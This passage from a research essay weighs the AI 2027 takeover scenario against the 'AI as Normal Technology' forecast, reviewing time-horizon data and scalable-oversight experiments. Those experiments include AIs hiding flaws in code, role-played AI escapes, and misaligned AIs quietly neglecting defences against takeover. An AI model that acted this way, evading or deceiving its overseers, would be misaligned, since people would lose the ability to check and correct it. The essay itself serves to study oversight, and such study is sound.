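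By August 2026 the team agreed that this was a serious weakness. It was unclear what time horizon, if any finite one, would amount to full coding automation, and people disagreed strongly about whether the trend should accelerate. The AI Futures Project therefore added methods based on company revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those guesses, the amount above 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

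The starting figure was uncertain too. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4. A METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would add almost a year. Kokotajlo took some comfort in all his methods giving nearly the same date, although he had chosen the inputs to each. The team acknowledged that it might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed its existing views.

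The largest revision followed an investigation of Anthropic by METR, which had access to the company's internal data. METR estimated that AI progress there was running at about twice its earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of AI 2027. They now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. With such a system, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

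Their simpler methods mostly agreed:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up for each point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
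| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because every method extends a recent trend and several use figures from the same company. The AI Futures Model had also failed a test, since less than three months earlier even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for what they had got wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The surprising result could also mean that METR's estimate is too high.

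Outsiders cannot settle that question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the conclusion but notes that a sceptic looking only at released models could see a single jump in capability in 2026 and no lasting change in the rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include models that Anthropic did not release.

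People who accept METR's estimate still disagree about what happens after AI automates AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved his forecast for that milestone much earlier but became only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. Progress will keep accelerating only if better AI supplies more research labour, that labour produces more research, and that research produces better AI, with enough gain at each step to make the next round faster. Davidson thinks better AI adds much more research labour than he had believed. The doubling at Anthropic also rules out the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra labour nearly useless, though computing power could still become a bottleneck later. Davidson expects automation to make progress two or three times faster even if it never accelerates beyond that, and he doubts that people could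 cope with that pace.

### The scenario's 2026 and the real one

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario's takeoff occupies 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. If the whole scenario unfolded at 65% of its predicted pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further.

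The score depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gave 58–66%, but treating each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August 2026 the team's estimate had risen to 70–90%, partly because of new data, but the team had also dropped some older predictions, including its benchmark scores for mid-2025. At least one of those was too high. In August 2025 a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 75%, compared with 85% in the scenario. Dropping stale predictions is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but it means the earlier and later scores are not directly comparable.

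The scenario was better on technology than on politics:

| | AI 2027's version of 2026 | The real 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | AI takes over much routine coding early in the year | Coding agents spread fast; Anthropic's Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year by February, nine months after release |
| Chinese government | Merges the country's leading AI projects by mid-year | No sign of this by August |
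| Chinese models | About six months behind the best American ones | About four months behind on a combined benchmark, probably more in practice |
| Security | The leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal staff | The authors judged in August that Anthropic and OpenAI could not |
| Public attention | Concern about AI rises | The survey the authors had chosen showed no change, their largest error |

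In AI 2027, the leading company still has no AI that can do all its research at the end of 2026, and real companies probably had none by then either. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, before its release. METR found the model substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

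These comparisons mostly concern capability, money and politics. They support the part of the scenario in which AI becomes more powerful quickly. They provide much less evidence about whether companies would lose the ability to supervise it, since AI could advance as fast as it does in AI 2027 while people could still read the models' reasoning.

### How far the time horizon has to go

The scenario's boldest measurable claim is about the length of tasks AIs can complete. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that if growth in this length kept speeding up, AIs could by March 2027 complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person years.

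METR has so far measured horizons in hours. Suppose that in November 2026 the best public models completed 27-hour tasks half the time, and that this horizon doubled every 3.6 months, slightly faster than the four months on METR's original chart. A working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times as long, so reaching it would take about 6.2 doublings, or 22 months, which leads to autumn 2028. By March 2027, the horizon would be only about 60 hours.

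The scenario also requires 80% reliability, which shortens the horizon. In 2025, METR measured the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, according to tdo. If the same ratio held for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, its 80% horizon would be about five hours. The table shows how the date for a one-year task changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | When AI completes a 2,000-hour task |
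|---|---|
| 27 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months | Autumn 2028 |
| Starting horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 | Between spring 2028 and early 2029 |
| 80% success, using GPT-5's ratio | Mid-2029 |
| Doubling every 196 days | Spring 2030 |

ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3, which moves the date by only about four months. The doubling time affects the date far more. The 196-day doubling time is the long-run trend since 2019 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). To meet the scenario's date, models would have to go from an 80% horizon of five hours to one of several thousand hours by March 2027, doubling roughly every two weeks.

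The 80% figures also depend on the curve METR fits to its results. For most tasks, METR measures length by paying skilled professionals to attempt them and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to task length. The model's 50% and 80% horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. Doubling the 80% horizon would bring the mid-2029 date forward by 3.6 months.

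A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and gave mixed results on the rest. If a company could tell in advance which tasks the model would reliably complete, it would need to check those much less.

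METR's time horizon measurements have become less certain as models have improved. Its earlier test set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January Cotra had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought that was much too low. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

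A tenfold increase in task length is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. For an AI, tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take them 30, but beyond that, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models had passed the 30-minute point shortly before AI 2027 appeared, so some of the acceleration seen at the time may have come from the choice of tasks. But that cannot explain why horizons have kept doubling every few months since.

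AI 2027 describes AIs that do a company's real work, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and can usually be scored by a computer. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. An employee who already knows the code may finish the same job much sooner. METR has also found that AI agents score substantially worse when people, rather than automatic tests, judge the whole result.

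Naam argues that this difference undermines the forecasts. At 80% success, the horizons in AI 2027 were 111 and 114 times as long as those he derived from internal data at OpenAI and Google. For OpenAI, his figures imply a horizon of about 12 minutes. Naam also considers the objection that some workplace tasks are impossible. If one task in five is impossible because a file is missing or the request makes no sense, even a perfect worker would only just reach the 80% threshold. Another objection is that Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind, may be well ahead of both companies.

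METR's measure and the company data can both be right, because they describe different work. Models are also improving at work that calls for judgement, though from a lower level. Newsroom America reports that METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The measure showing slower progress is more relevant to the scenario's date, since a superhuman coder has to do messy work as well as tidy work. The one showing faster progress already matters for oversight, because a company can produce more checkable code than its staff can read long before AI can manage a year-long project.

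### What a scenario can prove

A detailed scenario can show that an outcome is coherent. Writing one month by month forces its writers to explain who acts, what they know and why they do not stop, and somebody will probably notice if two parts contradict each other. AI 2027 does this well for oversight. It shows how a company could have a safety team, monitoring tools and real warning signs, and still lose control without anybody behaving absurdly. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to say which step could not happen.

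Showing that the outcome is likely requires more evidence. Suppose a story needs five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it probably won't come true even though each step is likely. If the first two steps then happen, the probability rises to 0.8³, or about 51%, although nobody has learned anything about the other three. In roughly the same way, evidence of rapid progress makes the catastrophe in AI 2027 more likely by confirming the early steps, but the later ones, on misalignment and on how leaders respond to warnings, remain about as uncertain as before.

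The conclusion about oversight depends on fewer steps than the whole scenario does. People could lose track of AI without a theft by Chinese spies, a 6–4 committee vote or a misaligned model, and they could do so in 2030 as easily as in 2027. It could also happen in more than one way. If failures of volume, speed, comprehension and legibility each had a 30% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. That figure exaggerates the danger, because the failures have common causes and some would be minor. If they always happened together, the chance would be only 30%. Still, it is a mistake to dismiss the oversight problem because multiplying the scenario's steps together gives a small probability.

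Readers are more likely to err by judging a scenario like AI 2027 too probable. A specific story is easier to imagine than a general claim, and people tend to treat what they can easily imagine as probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in the early 1980s. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be broken off. The second group gave the higher probability, even though relations could also be broken off without an invasion.

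AI 2027 is very detailed, and the detail can distort how people judge both its forecast and its record. When a memorable detail comes true, the rest of the story seems more credible, even if the detail has little to do with it. When one fails, such as the merger of China's AI projects, critics may reject parts that never depended on it. Readers can guard against both errors by removing a detail and asking whether the conclusion changes. Without the Chinese merger, OpenBrain's safety team would still be unable to understand the company's models. But the conclusion would change a good deal if those models reasoned in readable English.

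The date also matters, although the argument about oversight does not depend on a particular year. A delay from 2027 to 2030 would give researchers three more years to build better ways of checking AI, and governments more time to agree on limits. The delay would help little if AI companies spent those years deploying systems they could not check.

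## The opposing forecast of AI as a normal technology

Two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the fullest opposing forecast, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They think people can keep control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and they consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. Their timescale is slow by recent standards, but *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, notes that most people would have found it quite fast before ChatGPT.

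Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" to describe today's AI, to predict its future, and to recommend how people should treat it. The recommendation makes the forecast harder to test, since the forecast could fail just because companies and governments ignored the advice.

### Why better models change the economy slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods, applications and adoption. A large language model is a method, a coding agent built on it is an application, and adoption happens when people and organisations decide to use the agent. Narayanan later split adoption into two stages. Individuals start using a product fairly early, but organisations, professions and laws take much longer to adapt to it. A better model directly speeds up only the methods stage.

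His main example is the electric factory, which he described in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Steam-powered factories had one huge engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. When owners replaced the engine with an electric generator, they gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners had rearranged their factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

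AI faces similar obstacles. It has to work with existing computer systems, it lacks knowledge that professionals have never written down, and regulations prohibit some uses. The number of people with access to a tool is therefore a poor measure of how much they rely on it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are now old, but they show how far use can lag behind ability.

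Slow adoption would help oversight a good deal, because regulators, insurers and professional bodies could find a system's faults while few people depended on it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, so society has many chances to intervene after a company has built a model.

### Supervision as the work that remains

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, which includes specifying what it should do, supervising it and auditing the results. Narayanan compares the future office worker to a crane operator, who decides what to lift and has the machine lift it.

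He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. Before AI, writing the code was only about a third of the work. If AI made that third instantaneous and changed nothing else, a project would take two thirds as long, and engineers would finish 1.5 times as many in the same time. By the same arithmetic, the fivefold research speed-up that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected from a superhuman coder would require coding to be about four fifths of the work, though they did not derive their estimate that way.

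The two forecasts are closer on what work people will end up doing. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's researchers also spend most of their time trying to follow what the AIs have produced. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can do this job well, but in AI 2027 it becomes impossible within months.

"AI as Normal Technology" bases its forecast partly on a distinction between intelligence and power. Power is the ability to change the world, and it depends on things outside the AI, such as money, legal authority and access to equipment. An AI cannot acquire these merely by improving its own design. The paper also rejects the usual comparison between an AI and an unaided person. It argues that knowledge and tools limit human performance far more than biology does, and that AI is one of those tools. The relevant comparison is therefore between AI acting alone and people using AI.

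*AI as Normal Technology* treats control as ordinary engineering, backed by institutions that can enforce it. Its methods include auditing, monitoring and fail-safes. The guide to the paper says that controlling AI without aligning it does not seem particularly hard. Similarly, a bank doesn't need to know that every clerk is honest if no clerk can move a large sum alone.

The AI 2027 team disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, along with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. In their scenario, OpenBrain willingly gives Agent-4 its power, which is one answer to the argument about power. Narayanan would reply that nobody should hand over that much. In his keynote, he said that a world in which AIs own and run companies is already dystopian, even if the AIs are aligned.

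Much of this dispute is about how companies will behave, and Narayanan's own later work gives some reason to worry. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) describes Silicon Valley's dominant programme as almost entirely about automating human labour. Unger and Narayanan want researchers to build tools that strengthen people instead. If the industry keeps focusing on automation, the control that Narayanan and Kapoor forecast will be harder to maintain.

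### Adoption inside AI companies

The obstacles to adoption are weakest inside the companies that build AI. Their engineers understand the tools, can change the software around them, and don't need a regulator's permission to use a new model for research. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that by May 2026 Anthropic was attributing 80% of its merged code to its model Claude. An AI company could therefore be using an unreleased model to design its successor while a hospital is still debating whether to buy last year's model.

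That successor has not been released, so only the company's staff and any outsiders they admit can test it. When a company releases a model, millions of users try it on tasks its developers never considered, and journalists, customers and independent researchers report what goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for hospitals, courts and banks, and weakest for unreleased models used inside an AI company, as in AI 2027.

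### What the two sides agreed on

In November 2025, the two groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, brought them together and wrote the first draft. At a two-day workshop that July, participants from both sides had looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none.

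The statement distinguishes today's AI from "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI, if built within the next decade, would not be normal at all. They thought AI might outscore experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

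They agreed on a surprising amount about oversight:

- Alignment is unsolved, and tests will often miss misaligned behaviour.
- People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and limit its power accordingly.
- Current AIs should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including data centres and technology companies.
- Independent auditors should evaluate the most advanced systems during training as well as at the end.
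- Rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, so information about new capabilities and safety incidents should reach the public quickly.

A company that followed this advice would look very different from OpenBrain.

The groups still disagreed about whether control can last. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expected all control methods that don't rely on alignment to fail as AI systems became more superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected those methods to keep working alongside alignment. They also disagreed about recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen thought it could cause an explosion of new capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor thought constraints such as a shortage of real-world data would hold it back.

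One of the agreements no longer holds. In the statement, everyone thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 team agreed "only barely". A year later, that team thought AI of roughly this kind had about an even chance of arriving before 2028.

### Would defences keep up?

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts AI 2027's fast progress for the sake of argument but disputes its ending. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everybody else's defences barely change, even though medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that a world with such medicine could also protect itself much better against a biological attack.

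He estimates that better air filtering could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid testing and quarantine by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Each case of measles infects about 15 people where nobody is immune. With these defences, a disease that contagious would infect fewer than one person per case and die out. The factors are rough guesses, but the defence doesn't have to be perfect, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position to lose.

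Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Software developers could use AI to find bugs before releasing a program. People could have their own AI, loyal to them and slightly weaker than the one trying to persuade them, to analyse what they are told. These defences require several capable AIs controlled by different people or organisations, so he opposes letting a single company or country get far ahead. He also supports slowing down the most advanced AI.

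Kokotajlo replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that in the race ending nobody knows how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the AIs that people would ask to build the defences are misaligned. They could visibly fund many useful projects while neglecting the few that would stop a takeover. He feared that even a loyal AI would lose if it were six months behind, and he expected that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

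Tom Davidson was more hopeful in the same discussion. He argued that a six-month lag might not matter much, because building factories and weapons takes years. He also suggested checking an AI's sincerity by asking it for the 50 most promising defences and having human experts draw up their own list. If the AI left out a good idea that the experts found, people would have reason to suspect the AI. Kokotajlo answered that the omission would also have innocent explanations, and that suspicious employees would struggle to convince their colleagues.

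Buterin makes the stronger case about how easily humanity would die, and Kokotajlo himself conceded that real events would probably be messier than the AI 2027 scenario. But the defences Buterin describes do little to restore oversight unless at least one capable AI is trustworthy, and people would need oversight to know which one.

### Smaller steps between models

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, thinks AI 2027 makes the jumps between models too large. He expects several companies to train and release models quickly, so that each model differs only a little from the one before and, if developers do their job well, is better aligned. He agrees with AI 2027 that a single company using its models only internally would be risky.

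Kokotajlo answers that developers cannot measure alignment well enough to know whether it is improving. Their tests catch some kinds of misalignment and miss others. If developers fix only what the tests catch, each model will look better than the last while the hidden faults persist or get worse.

Releasing models in smaller steps makes some checks easier. Suppose a company's models become ten times as capable in a year, on some suitable scale. If it makes two releases, each model is about 3.2 times as capable as its predecessor; if it makes six, each is only about 1.5 times as capable. With the smaller gap, a trusted older model would have a much better chance of supervising the next one. However, testers would have two months for each release instead of six, and by the end of the year the newest model would be just as far ahead of its human reviewers either way.

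Barak's argument also depends on companies releasing what they build. If they hold back some of their strongest models, as Anthropic has, the steps the public sees may differ from the steps inside the company.

### The forecast in 2026

The record so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor on reliability. In his July keynote, Narayanan presented tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The tests covered whether an agent gave consistent results, coped with small changes, knew when it had failed, and avoided irreversible damage. Consistency greatly affects how much a reviewer has to check. If an agent with 70% accuracy always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, people can safely give it those tasks. If it instead fails unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, somebody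 has to check all of its work.

The evidence on everyday assistants is similar. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan had said he would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. In November 2026 the OpenClaw Foundation tested agents on 100 everyday tasks, using short requests and realistic collections of emails, spreadsheets and receipts. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that even with the leading models, agents failed to fully complete four in ten tasks on average. This result does not count against AI 2027, however, because both sides expected such failures in their joint statement.

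Software engineering has also gone roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In a note about Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan observed that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers. Teams release software moderately faster, but the benefit to users remains unclear, and problems with code quality and maintenance have appeared. Those problems are less reassuring for oversight, since people employed to supervise AI may not supervise it well.

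Research is harder to judge. Narayanan's group gave agents a few thousand dollars and an open-ended machine learning problem that human researchers had already studied but not yet published on. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The three see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. OpenAI's internal results also show that its agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running models, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. But Narayanan accepts that agents may soon overcome their weaknesses in research, and his argument does not require those weaknesses to last.

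Narayanan and Kapoor's view of self-improvement has shifted more. In 2025 they wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to it. By July 2026 Narayanan thought it achievable in the laboratory, though he denied that it would quickly lead to superintelligence or mass unemployment. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because some work is too hard to specify as a task, and he welcomes this because it leaves enough points at which people can intervene. But he also writes that human control could break down under "full" self-improvement, a closed loop without people, and he suggests regulating it directly. This position is much closer to AI 2027's central worry than the original essay was.

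### What would favour each forecast

Neither better benchmark scores nor a disappointing product would settle the dispute. Both sides expect scores to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if capabilities keep improving fast, so they complained when people adopted their view after the underwhelming release of GPT-5. The following evidence would be more useful.

| What to observe | Would favour normal technology | Would favour AI 2027 |
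|---|---|---|
| Research speed once AI does most research tasks | Levels off as human decisions and experiments hold it back | Keeps accelerating |
| Open-ended research by AI | Experts still reject it years after AI masters checkable tasks | Experts soon accept it |
| Reliability of agents | Improves slowly despite better models | Catches up with accuracy |
| Forecasting elections, and persuading people to act against their interests | Trained people with simple tools keep up with AI | AI clearly beats them |
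| Limits on what AI can access | Hold as models improve | Fail, or companies remove them |

METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled fits either forecast. The joint statement allowed for research to accelerate before strong AGI, "but not dramatically so", and gave no figure. If the pace stays at double, that would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, but a rise to four and then eight times the old pace would be very hard for them to explain. Outsiders can see whether hospitals and law firms adopt AI slowly, but they need access from AI companies to learn how fast research is accelerating and whether the limits on unreleased models hold.

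## An experiment on weaker AIs checking stronger ones

In *AI 2027*, people come to rely on weaker AIs to supervise stronger ones, which fails in one ending and works in the other. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often such supervision succeeds. They had AI models play four games in which one side was the overseer and the other tried to defeat it. They estimated that an overseer 400 points below its opponent on a common scale of ability would succeed between 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game.

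### Measuring an overseer's chances

The scale is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo developed for chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If an overseer's rating is *gap* points below its opponent's, its chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)).

Equally rated players each win half the time. An overseer rated 200 points below its opponent wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points below wins 9%.

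Engels and colleagues call the overseer the Guard and its opponent the Houdini. For each game, they gave every model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They could then see how much a model's skill at each role improved as its general ability rose. For example, a model rated 400 points higher in general ability might be rated only 100 points higher at hiding a flaw in a program.

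The researchers expected skill at a game to rise with general ability only between two plateaus. Below the lower one, players are so weak that being slightly cleverer doesn't help, as with toddlers at chess. Above the upper one, there is nothing left to improve, as with perfect players of noughts and crosses, who always draw. The researchers tested this on a simple counting game in which the first player to reach 21 wins. The weakest models were all about equally bad, skill rose with general ability among the middling ones, and the strongest had found the winning strategy.

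The upper plateau is good for oversight if the overseer can reach it. For example, anyone who knows the rules can check a completed sudoku, no matter how clever the person who filled it in is. The lower plateau is more worrying, because an overseer on it doesn't get better at oversight by becoming slightly more capable. Engels and colleagues assumed in their estimates for the four oversight games that neither side had reached its upper plateau.

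### The four games

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the one secret enemy among them | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two AIs argue opposite sides | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
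| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that another AI has hidden in a program | Attackers improve faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping in a role-played story | Overseers improve, opponents hardly at all | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but guessing would be right half the time, and the judge did less than two percentage points better than that. In the other games, a player who acted at random would almost never win.

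The table's figures are extrapolations, because the 14 models' general ratings ran only from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap tested was 274 points. This matters most for Backdoor Code, where even the strongest attackers won only about half their games against the weakest overseers, and the 10% figure comes from extending the trend lines beyond the tested range. More capable attackers were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but overseers caught their working flaws just as often as those of weaker attackers. The attackers' advantage might therefore stop growing once nearly all their flaws work.

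*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* puts the overseer's chance of success near zero when the gap exceeds roughly 1,000 points, except in Debate, where it levels off at about 50%.

### Chains of overseers

The success rates at 400 points already assume that overseers get some help. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes trusted and checks the next. This divides the capability gap into smaller steps, but every step has to succeed.

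Whether this helps depends mainly on the overseer's head start, meaning its advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. Suppose that both sides gain equally from general ability. If the total gap is *D* points, the head start is *h* points and the chain has *n* equal steps, the chance that every step succeeds is

[1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *h*)/400))]^*n*.

For a total gap of 1,000 points, the formula gives these results:

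| Number of steps | No head start | Head start of 600 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 41% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 62% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 58% |

Without a head start, the overseer wins less than half the time at every step, however small the step, so a longer chain only adds chances to lose. With a head start of 600 points, it beats an equal opponent 97% of the time, and smaller steps let it keep more of that advantage. Beyond five or six steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller steps.

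Engels and colleagues found that the best number of steps rose with the capability gap in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where overseers gain more from general ability than their opponents do. In Backdoor Code, two steps worked best for a middle range of gaps, and one step worked best for wider ones.

If failures are independent, a chain of ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time succeeds only about 35% of the time. For the whole chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time. If instead one hidden flaw would defeat either every step or none, the whole chain would still succeed 90% of the time. People might also discover a failure later and go back.

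The chain of Safer models in AI 2027's slowdown ending has few steps at which it could fail, but each step is a large jump in capability. The chain depends on the overseer having a large advantage, which Safer-2 gets from being able to read Safer-3's reasoning. But the overseers in the four games had to judge their opponents by what those opponents said and did.

### Why a debate might be easier to judge

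The structure of a contest can also give an overseer an advantage. In a debate, the judge does not have to find the mistake, because one of the debaters has a reason to point it out. Suppose two AIs disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers. The one defending a wrong total has to give a subtotal for each half of the list, and at least one subtotal must be wrong. Its opponent picks that half, and they divide it again. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, so the judge can settle the dispute by looking up that number instead of adding up the whole list.

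Formal work has extended this idea to harder problems. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), some protocols guarantee that a few human judgments are enough to catch a wrong claim. But many real questions do not divide neatly into parts that a person can judge. A dishonest debater might make a long argument in which everyone suspects an error but nobody can find it, or might appeal to the judge's prejudices.

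Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the earlier results and found them mixed. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, because they could quote the relevant passages. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

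Carro and colleagues then ran five experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Each person chose between two statements before and after reading one debate. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised individual accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left judges wrong more than four times in ten, while consultancy made no significant difference. Groups that combined their answers in a weighted vote improved from 45.8% to 65.3%.

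Weaker AI judges benefited less from debate. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Panels of AI judges did not help significantly. In panels of similar judges, outnumbered judges switched their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer one explanation for such uneven results. They had a strong model solve programming problems and logic puzzles, a second copy of that model criticise the answer, and a weaker model judge it. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that weighs right and wrong answers equally. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers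 from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a company could test both conditions before relying on a critic.

Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted, so training would reward fewer mistakes. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique may provide most of the benefit with less computation. However, every task had an answer that a computer could check, and debate would be most useful where no such check exists.

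### Overseers who already trust the AI

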